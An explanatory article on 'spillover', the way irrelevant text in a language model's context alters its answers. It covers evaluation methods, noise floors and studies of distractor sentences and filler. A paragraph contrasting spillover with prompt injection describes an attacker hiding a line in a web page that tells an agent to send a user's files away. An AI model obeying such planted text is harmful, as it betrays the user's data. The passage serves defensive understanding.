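# How irrelevant material in a language model's context changes its behavior on unrelated tasks

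## What irrelevant context is and how it reaches a model

A large language model produces its answer from all the text it receives, called its context. The user's question is usually a small part of that text. The rest may be standing instructions, earlier conversation, documents or the output of software tools, and some of it is irrelevant to the question. This irrelevant material can still change the answer. It can cause an error in a calculation, shift an estimate toward a nearby number, or supply behavior that the model imitates in unrelated tasks. Spillover is a change that irrelevant context causes in a model's behavior on a task.

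Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task) to make a program print dates as 2026-12-05 instead of 12/5/26. The agent has opened the right source file, but its context also contains a server log several thousand lines long, a web page about a different program, and yesterday's chat, in which the developer complained about a landlord. The log, the web page and the chat don't change which edit is correct, but they could still affect what the agent does, depending on how the model uses its context.

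### How a model uses its context

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once, counted in tokens. *Context windows*, a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, counts the model's reply and everything in the request toward it: the system prompt (standing instructions that usually come from whoever built the application), every message, tool results, images, documents and the definitions of the available tools. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's latest models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so these windows can hold a great deal of irrelevant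 text.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others. Irrelevant text can therefore make the correct answer less likely without contradicting it, simply by making something else more likely.

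Earlier tokens influence the scores through attention. A model contains many components called attention heads, and each head takes a weighted sum of information from the tokens so far:

$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p$$

The term $v_p$ is the information the head takes from position $p$, and the weights $\alpha_p$ are positive and sum to one. In the date task, useful heads put most of their weight on the code that formats dates. In the standard design, though, every token the head can attend to gets some weight, and any weight on the server log leaves less for the source file. No earlier step removes the text about the landlord before the model processes the context.

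The same machinery makes in-context learning possible, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without changing its weights (here the internal numbers learned in training, not attention weights). Given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next English word without being told to. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) argues that this ability entails sensitivity to earlier tokens, so irrelevant text can act as a structured cue and not just as noise. A model that used only the question would be immune to spillover, but it couldn't learn from examples or read a document.

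### When context is irrelevant

As a first definition, context $c$ is irrelevant to question $q$ if adding $c$ does not change the correct answer to $q$. The same text can therefore be irrelevant to one question and relevant to another. A server log, for example, is irrelevant to a question about date formats but relevant to a question about why the server crashed.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years. Claire is therefore 18 now, and Jessica is 24. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. It gives numerical information about the same people's ages, but the answer is still 24. A distractor (a piece of irrelevant context that an experimenter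 plants) can therefore be entirely on topic. Shi and colleagues had to check by hand that their added sentences did not change the solutions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) avoided most of that work by using made-up words of random letters, which carry almost no recognizable content.

When a question has no single correct answer, the definition can apply to the distribution of answers instead. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked models to choose "he" or "she" for the blank in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender, so an unbiased model would pick each pronoun half the time. The researchers then added a sentence before it about the same two people, using a pronoun for the customer. Because the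 customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's, even a biased model should have kept its original proportions. The proportions shifted in all the models tested, and the customer's pronoun became the most informative predictor of the choice.

It is harder to tell whether context is irrelevant when the user asks for advice. *The Severance Problem*, a 2026 paper on what assistants do not know about their users, gives the example "Should I take this job offer?" The answer depends on facts about the person that the question leaves out. Yesterday's complaint about the landlord is irrelevant to a date format, but it may well matter to this decision if the job is in another city. If the complaint changes the advice, the model may simply have made good use of evidence.

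Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give this kind of inference a form. They treat a stored preference as evidence about what the user wants, and apply Bayes' rule. Leaving out their term for the response itself, the rule is

$$P(i \mid m, q) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

where $i$ is the user's intent, $m$ the stored memory and $q$ the request. Their example is a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with sleep. The memory alone makes energetic tracks a good guess, so $P(i \mid m)$ is high for them. But hardly anyone who wanted energetic tracks would ask for help with sleep, so $P(q \mid i, m)$ is tiny, and the product favors something calm. For a request for workout music, the same memory would rightly shape the answer.

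To test this, Feng and colleagues gave each pair of a preference and a request one of three labels. "Ignore" means the preference should play no part in the response, "Support" means suggestions based on it belong alongside general ones, and "Dominate" means it should determine the response. When the reference label was Ignore, human annotators who could not see that label chose it 86% of the time. The four models tested chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, even when prompted to judge whether each memory applied. People do not fully agree on what is irrelevant to an open-ended request, but they disagree far too little to explain the models' scores.

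For open-ended requests, then, a changed answer counts as spillover only once someone has shown that the context should have made no difference. Sometimes that is easy. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic facial surgery, and an explanation of language models that opens with an unrelated food preference. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds a less obvious group, in which a reasonable inference and a mistaken one look most alike. These "baiting" questions superficially resemble something in the user's profile but are not about it.

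### Five kinds of context

Even for a plain factual question, "irrelevant" covers texts that have little in common. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question of which continent Greece is on with four sentences. Three state that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, and that Greece is in Asia, and the fourth is Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence about colorless green ideas. A common definition in document retrieval research counts all four as irrelevant because none contains the information needed to answer correctly. Niu and colleagues object that the four are unlikely to influence a model in the same way.

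Later work uses a finer division. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, set out five kinds of context, with examples that come before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is":

| Kind | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | The correct answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. |
| Counterfactual | A competing, false answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. |
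| Related | The same sort of fact about something else | The capital of France is Paris. |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | Computers are useful. |
| Random | An arbitrary token or short string | Calculator. |

The kinds differ in how they move the model's score for "Berlin", and even in the direction.

The first definition needs a second condition to exclude golden context. The correct answer is Berlin with or without the sentence about Berlin, but that sentence is relevant because it is evidence. Irrelevant context must therefore leave the correct answer unchanged and supply no evidence about it. Whether the Munich sentence is irrelevant depends on the task. It is a false statement that should change nothing if the question is about the world, but it is the answer if the question is about what a particular document says.

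The sentences about Paris, computers and a calculator all meet both conditions, so all three are irrelevant in the broad sense, although the table gives that label only to the one about computers. Related text, such as the Paris sentence, is the hardest to call irrelevant, because it also serves as an example of the task and can clarify an ambiguous question. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the fragment "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia's primary language in front, the top continuations included "Spanish" instead. The added sentence contained no facts about Argentina, but it showed which sense of "language" was meant, and it was reasonable for the model to use it that way.

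The scheme works better for questions about single facts than for longer problems. For instance, the sentence about Claire's father shares a person and a topic with the question, so it is not "irrelevant" in the narrow sense, and none of the other four labels fits it well either.

### How irrelevant text gets into the context

Some irrelevant context is loaded before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user's request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens, but about 7,850 tokens have loaded before it: 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of notes on the project, 680 of the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, and smaller amounts for the user's general preferences, the computer's settings, and lists of tools and skills. Much of this is loaded in case a task needs it, so any one task will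 leave part of it unused.

Tool output adds more text to the context. In the same session, the agent reads four files totaling 6,900 tokens and runs the test suite, which returns another 1,200. Nearly all of that bears on the login bug. When the user then asks about session timeouts, the earlier files and test results are still in the context. Text that was relevant becomes irrelevant when the task changes. Other agents accumulate different material. Zhang and colleagues mention research agents that work from noisy web results and computer-use agents that go through long runs of screenshots. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends clearing old tool results because an agent rarely needs the raw output again.

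Earlier conversation builds up in the same way. Each user message and each reply normally stays in the context in full as input for later turns, so the model's own past answers can also become irrelevant context.

Many applications search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and paste the best matches into the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. Stored memory often works in a similar way, but the search covers notes about the user instead of documents. Hu and colleagues examined what memory systems returned for questions unrelated to the user's earlier topics. The systems should have returned nothing, but they supplied a substantial number of entries, most of them with little similarity to the question. A stricter similarity threshold would remove some of these entries,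 but it would not remove the rhythm preference in the sleep example, which the search retrieves because the note and the question are both about music.

### Spillover, prompt injection and retrieval failure

Two other problems also come from text in the context, and both are easy to confuse with spillover.

In prompt injection, the text contains an instruction that the user did not give. An attacker might hide a line in a web page telling any agent that reads it to send the user's files to some address, and the danger is that the model obeys. The server log in the date example contains no instructions, and nobody wrote it to influence an agent, so any effect it has on the edit comes from its presence alone. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would find nothing to remove. Evidence about spillover also does not show how well a model resists attacks, and Kukreja and colleagues explicitly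 exclude adversarial inputs from their findings. An agent that reads web pages needs defenses against both spillover and prompt injection because it is exposed to both.

Retrieval failure is the opposite mistake. The model fails to find or use something it needs in the context, such as one sentence in a long contract. Anthropic calls a general tendency of this kind "context rot", in which a model recalls information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. In spillover, the model has all the information it needs. The question about Jessica's age includes every fact required to answer it, and its four short sentences are too brief for anything to get lost. Yet Shi and colleagues found that adding a single irrelevant sentence like the one in that question led the models of the time to wrong answers.

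A model can score well on retrieval and still show spillover. Google's *Long context* reports retrieval above 99% for its Gemini models. Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before self-contained test questions. In all eight models they tested, including one Gemini model, the success rate on individual questions changed by more than chance would explain. In long agent sessions, spillover and poor retrieval can occur together, because an old log that draws attention away from the source file also makes the relevant line harder to find.

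## Measuring whether irrelevant text changed an answer

Suppose the coding agent with the server log in its context makes a wrong edit to the date code. The log may have caused the mistake, but the agent might have made it anyway. The agent chooses tokens partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a single failure is very weak evidence of spillover. To show that the log mattered, an experimenter has to find that the agent fails more often with it than without it.

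### The paired comparison

The usual method is a paired comparison, in which a model answers the same question with and without the irrelevant context. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer and keeps its wording, the model, the model's settings and the grading rule the same, so that only the context differs. The model answers many times in each condition, and the share of correct answers estimates its probability of answering correctly. For example, if an agent makes the right edit in 18 of 20 attempts without an irrelevant log in its context and in 11 of 20 with it, the estimated change in that probability is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. The experimenter repeats this for hundreds of questions and records the change for each one.

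Both conditions need the same questions because questions differ in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. The same ten-point gap on a single exam is much stronger evidence. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the scores on a question in the two conditions, the variance of the difference is

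$$\mathrm{Var}[A-B] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

When a model answers the same questions with and without the irrelevant text, hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both. The covariance between the scores is therefore positive, which makes their difference less noisy than it would be with two separate sets of questions.

Pairing removes much of what Wang calls data noise, which comes from having one particular sample of questions. It doesn't reduce prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over several answers to each question does reduce it. Wang calculates the effect of both methods for two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model gives one answer per problem and the analysis ignores the pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage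 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares different models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model in two contexts.

Wang considers it brittle to replace repeated sampling with a fixed random seed or a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Either approach produces one answer per condition, which shows whether that answer changed but not whether the model became less reliable. The output may also not be repeatable under these settings. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found that scoring identical text in separate batches produced different scores.

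### Choosing the control

The bare question with no added context is a poor control on its own. Adding a server log also makes the input longer, moves the question and may introduce a new format. If accuracy falls, any of these changes or the log's content could be the reason.

Irrelevant text can change an answer through its length alone. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With about 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The models are now old, and the effect varied among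 them. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o kept its perfect score on a simple addition task, and Gemini's score on grade-school math rose. Still, an experimenter who compares a long log with no log cannot rule out an effect of length.

The effect of a problem's position can also depend on the filler around it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed math problems at the end or in the middle of different kinds of filler. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. When the filler was ordinary prose, its scores at the two positions were within 2 points of each other. A test that used only the end position, or only prose, would have missed the failure. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, lost no accuracy in the middle of worked solutions at any length,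 but lost 22 points in the middle of unanswered questions. Each condition had only 50 problems, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, so the largest drops are reliable but many of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

Format can cause errors too. In the same study, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower on multiple-choice science questions when each question followed a series of unanswered questions than when there was no filler. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the models confused the formats. The models may have been unsure which question to answer, which is a different problem from being distracted while answering the right one.

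A better design therefore includes several controls. For the server log, the experimenter could test the source file alone, the file with an empty tool result, the file with a tool result containing neutral text as long as the log, and the file with the log itself. The difference between the first two comes mostly from format, the difference between the second and third comes mostly from length, and the difference between the last two comes from the content of the log. The neutral text must also be irrelevant to the question. Kukreja and colleagues removed any of their longer passages that overlapped in wording or meaning with the subject or the answer. It also helps to vary the form of the irrelevant material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a study of how context shortens reasoning, compares problems presented alone with the same problems placed after Shakespeare's plays, inside a larger task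 and in a conversation of several turns.

### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with made-up words is the most thorough use of the paired comparison so far. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that were common in English, and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. One context begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk". They put each context before the question as a separate user message.

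The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA (multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. The researchers turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level for models that always reason, so the models gave an answer and a brief explanation with little or no prior working.

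Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without context, and $s_{ij}$ the probability after context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

A negative value means that the irrelevant text hurt. The ordinary way to summarize a benchmark of $N$ questions is to average these changes, but gains then cancel losses. Zhang and colleagues add two measures. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

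$$\mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the questions that suffered most. To compute it, sort the changes from most negative to most positive, write $\Delta_{(1)}, \Delta_{(2)}, \dots$ for the sorted values, and take the first $m$, where $m$ is $K$ percent of the questions, rounded up:

$$\mathrm{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

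The study uses the worst tenth, so $K = 10$.

Suppose a test has ten questions. With irrelevant context, a model's probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on two questions, rises from 0.3 to 0.8 on another two, and stays the same on the remaining six. The average change is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0, while INS is (4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.20. WTD is 0.5 for the worst fifth of the questions but only 0.25 for the worst two-fifths, because the larger tail includes two unchanged questions, so a WTD figure means little without the size of the tail.

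The real results had the same pattern. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and 27 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations had an average change of 2.1 points or less. But INS reached 13.6% and WTD 53.2%. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks in percentage points, with INS and WTD corrected for sampling noise.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | INS | WTD | GPQA: average change | INS | WTD |
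|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
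| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The last row shows why INS does not measure harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest INS on GPQA largely because the made-up words improved its answers. Mistral Large 3 had a slightly lower INS there, but lost more than half its accuracy points on the worst tenth of questions. A low INS can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it originally answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much.

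Results on most questions hardly changed. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Some of the affected questions were easy. GPT-5.4 calculated 22/2 + 9 as 20 without context, but in one response after the made-up words it added 11 and 9 and got 19. Asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, a consonant, without context and correctly chose E with it. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes. Calculation slips made up 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro, and nearly all the new errors on SimpleQA were false facts.

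The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02). Noisy measurements can push a correlation toward zero, so the researchers randomly split each model's trials into two halves and compared the changes in each half. The average correlation between halves was 0.73. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. So researchers can't make one list of fragile questions for all models, or find one model's weak points by testing another.

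One weakness of the design is that its baseline is the bare question, so the measured change combines the effects of the made-up words, the added length and the extra message. The formula also averages over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value, which lets opposite effects cancel. If one context raises accuracy on a question by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, together they contribute nothing to INS. The typical effect of a single context is therefore at least as large as INS.

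### The noise floor

INS and WTD have a statistical problem that the plain average does not. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.5 on a question and the context has no effect at all. With 20 draws in each condition, the two observed shares will still usually differ. The standard deviation of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

and the expected size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.13. In a plain average over many questions these random gaps cancel. In INS they cannot, because the absolute value makes every one of them positive. A benchmark of such questions would show an INS of about 13% from chance alone.

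This apparent effect is the noise floor, and it is higher for WTD because picking the worst tenth of questions means picking the ones with the worst luck. On the same imaginary benchmark, chance alone would produce a WTD of about 27%. The expected gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it from 0.13 to 0.025 takes about 500 draws per condition. Real benchmarks have lower floors because a given model gets many of their questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the expected gap with 20 draws is about 0.05.

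Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor with a bootstrap. For each question, they draw with replacement from the 20 answers given without context to simulate a baseline and ten context groups. All of these come from the same set of answers, so any difference between them is noise. They compute INS and WTD on the simulated data and repeat this 1,000 times. The average of each measure is its floor, which they subtract from the observed value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed WTD of 20.6% minus a floor of 10.6% leaves 10.0%, so about half of the observed value was noise. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the observed WTD of 65.3% minus a floor of 12.1% leaves 53.2%. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the observed INS of 6.6% minus a floor of 5.3% leaves only 1.3%, and the floor lies within the observed value's confidence interval of 5.2% to 8.2%.

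Zhang and colleagues warn that this subtraction gives a biased estimate of the effect, which can be too low or too high. When a question's accuracy really drops by 0.5, random error is about as likely to shrink the observed drop as to enlarge it, so the observed drop still averages about 0.5. Subtracting a floor of 0.13 would remove part of a real effect. The bootstrap can also underestimate the floor. A model with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets all 20 answers right more than a third of the time, and when it does, every pretend group is perfect too and the estimated noise is zero.

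A second analysis avoids most of this problem for WTD. The researchers split the trials in two, using one half to find the most degraded questions and the other to measure how much they had degraded, so bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. In 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, this gave a higher WTD than the subtraction did, such as 12.0% instead of 10.0% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. All the confidence intervals were above zero. The degradation on the worst-affected questions is therefore real, and the published main figures probably understate it.

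Reusing the same trials can also create false patterns in other measurements. The study tested whether answers changed more on questions where GPT-5.4 was already uncertain. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66 on a log-odds scale when both were measured from all the trials, but 0.21 when each was measured from separate trials. Uncertainty helps identify questions whose answers are likely to change, but much less than a correlation of 0.66 would imply, and it gives almost no indication of whether the answers will get better or worse.

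### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Made-up words are rare in practice, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three produced instability. The conversation consistently produced the highest INS, perhaps because it looked most like the task. The ranking by WTD varied between benchmarks, with made-up words doing the most damage of the four on MMLU-Pro and the least on SimpleQA. The types of context affected only partly the same questions, with an average correlation between types of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

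Even ten tokens of context produced some instability. Longer contexts generally produced more, though GPT-5.5's WTD stopped growing after 100 tokens while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short context can therefore detect that a model is unstable, but it poorly predicts which questions will fail in a long session.

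Letting the model reason before answering helped considerably. For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and brought it close to GPT-5.5. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step, its WTD fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro but only from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA, perhaps because working through a problem helps more with arithmetic than with recalling a fact. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce WTD for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Since the main results come from models with reasoning off or at its minimum, they overstate how unstable the same models are at the reasoning settings many people use.

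Instability also increased with training. For models with public weights, Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct option directly, which removes sampling noise. They used the older MMLU benchmark and contexts of 1,000 tokens. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, instability appeared gradually during pretraining as the model became more capable. It rose substantially when the developers fine-tuned the model on example responses, and again when they trained it on preferences between responses. In two other families, the finished assistant was also less stable than the base model. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, and its WTD rose from 24.5% to 40.7%. The base model had less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the increase in WTD. That doesn't explain the increase in Qwen3.5-9B, whose WTD rose from 13.7%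 to 21.3% while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

### Lost evidence and shifted bias

A fall in accuracy does not reveal its cause. When the facts needed for an answer are in a long context, the model may have failed to use them, or it may have used them and still answered wrongly because the surrounding text made it more inclined to say "no" to everything. Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* distinguishes these cases with a method called matched-prior subtraction, which adds a control prompt that keeps the distractors, format and length but removes the content of the evidence. The model's answer to this control shows which answer it favors without the evidence.

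To see how this works, take the premises "If the alarm is on, the light is on" and "The light is off", separated by pages of irrelevant text from the question "Is the alarm off?" The correct answer is yes. Let $L$ be the log-odds of that answer, $\log(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$, which is positive when the model favors yes. The effect of the evidence is then

$$E = L_{\text{with evidence}} - L_{\text{control}}$$

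Suppose $L$ is −0.5 with the premises and −2.0 in the control. The model wrongly answers no, but $E$ is +1.5, so the premises moved it strongly toward yes. It still answers no because it started too far toward no. Using the control's −2.0 as the threshold instead of zero would give the correct answer. If $L$ were −2.0 in both prompts, $E$ would be zero, and the model would have made no use of the premises.

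Sainath applied this to three open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 families. For several rules of inference, many apparent failures of logic turned out to be shifted biases, and simple corrections to the decision rule raised accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.93 in what Sainath calls the oracle setting. But no single correction worked everywhere. The size of the bias depended on whether the evidence was at the front, in the middle, at the end or scattered through the text. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and best suits questions with two possible answers.

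A shift in a model's bias can also produce high instability with no change in average accuracy. If irrelevant text makes a model more inclined to say yes, the model will do better on questions whose answer is yes and worse on the others. On a balanced test, the two effects could cancel. A preference for a particular answer letter could have a similar effect on the multiple-choice results of Zhang and colleagues, but it could not explain the SimpleQA results, because SimpleQA has no answer options.

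### The experimenter's choices

By now the experimenter has made many decisions: which model, which irrelevant text, how long, in what position, with how much reasoning, and how large a tail to report. Each can change the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such choices can go, using anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers:

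$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2430$$

For each combination, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect, positive when the estimate moves toward the anchor, and negative when it moves away. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show a human-like effect and report the effect as robust, or pick combinations that show no effect.

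The spread may partly reflect real differences in the effect between models and questions. Only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyze the same data; the other factors define 1,215 different experiments. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The problem is running many versions and reporting only a few. Similarly, an experimenter who tries ten irrelevant sentences on each question and keeps the most damaging one will measure the worst case, which is useful to know but is not the typical effect.

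Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. The proposed template asks for exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the rules for excluding responses and a history of any pilot tests. Researchers who want to cover many combinations can register the whole set and report all of it. Some economists object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them, and that rerunning the published version doesn't uncover the results of the others. A stronger objection is that preregistration cannot stop a dishonest researcher from searching first and registering afterwards, although a false account of the pilot tests would be on record.

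### Averages and tails

There is a good case that recent models are robust to irrelevant text on average, which is what matters to many users. Most of the average changes that Zhang and colleagues measured are tiny. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that adding completely irrelevant information also left the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, almost unchanged for most models that judge whether text is safe. The average is the right measure for someone who uses a model to label a million documents, where every error matters equally, because they care about the total number of errors.

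Irrelevant text can also change the average score. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, describes a test in which adding irrelevant documents reduced scores on factual questions by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context cut the loss to 10%. The size of the original drop may be partly due to the prompt, which included four example questions whose documents contained the answers. These examples may have taught the model to look for the final answer in documents that did not contain it.

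The stronger reason to look at the tail is that people usually act on individual answers. Frohmann and colleagues found a close parallel in models that score passages for relevance to a query. Five versions of a model were almost equal in average ranking quality, within 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they shuffled the passages, the sets that passed a fixed cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable. Comparing the five on ranking quality alone would have missed this difference.

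A model's answers to some questions may be fragile under any change to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a trailing space changed an answer. Their experiment has no condition with such a trivial change, so it cannot show how much of the instability is specific to irrelevant context. Also, when the average change is zero, the model makes as many errors as before, but on different questions.

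A stable average is little help to a developer who has tested a particular request. If the coding agent makes the date edit correctly in 19 of 20 trials on a clean prompt, the developer will expect it to work in a real session, and improvement on some other task doesn't make up for a drop to 9 in 20. When an agent takes many steps, one such failure can also cause errors in later steps. The average is enough to estimate total errors over many independent questions, but anyone relying on a specific answer needs to test that question in the kind of context the model will actually have. This requires many samples. Collecting 40 answers to each of 500 questions means generating 20,000 answers for one model on one benchmark.

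## Irrelevant facts and filler text in problem solving

A model may use an irrelevant fact in its solution because, unlike random letters, the fact can look like part of the problem. Longer irrelevant text can also hurt performance through its length or by changing how long the model reasons. Much of the early research used school arithmetic because each problem has one answer, and a researcher can check that an added sentence doesn't change it.

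### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. They added irrelevant sentences, which they made by filling templates with names and numbers. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The researchers added that her neighbor buys new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months.

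The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, from 2022. It solved the original soap problem with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a worked solution and the model writes out its own steps. When the extra sentence was added, it multiplied $8 by 12 months and answered $96. With a different prompt, which had the model first break the problem into smaller questions, it answered $960 because it used the neighbor's number and had Maria buying soap every 10 months. The $96 answer didn't use that number, so an irrelevant sentence can cause an error even when the model doesn't use the sentence's number in its calculation.

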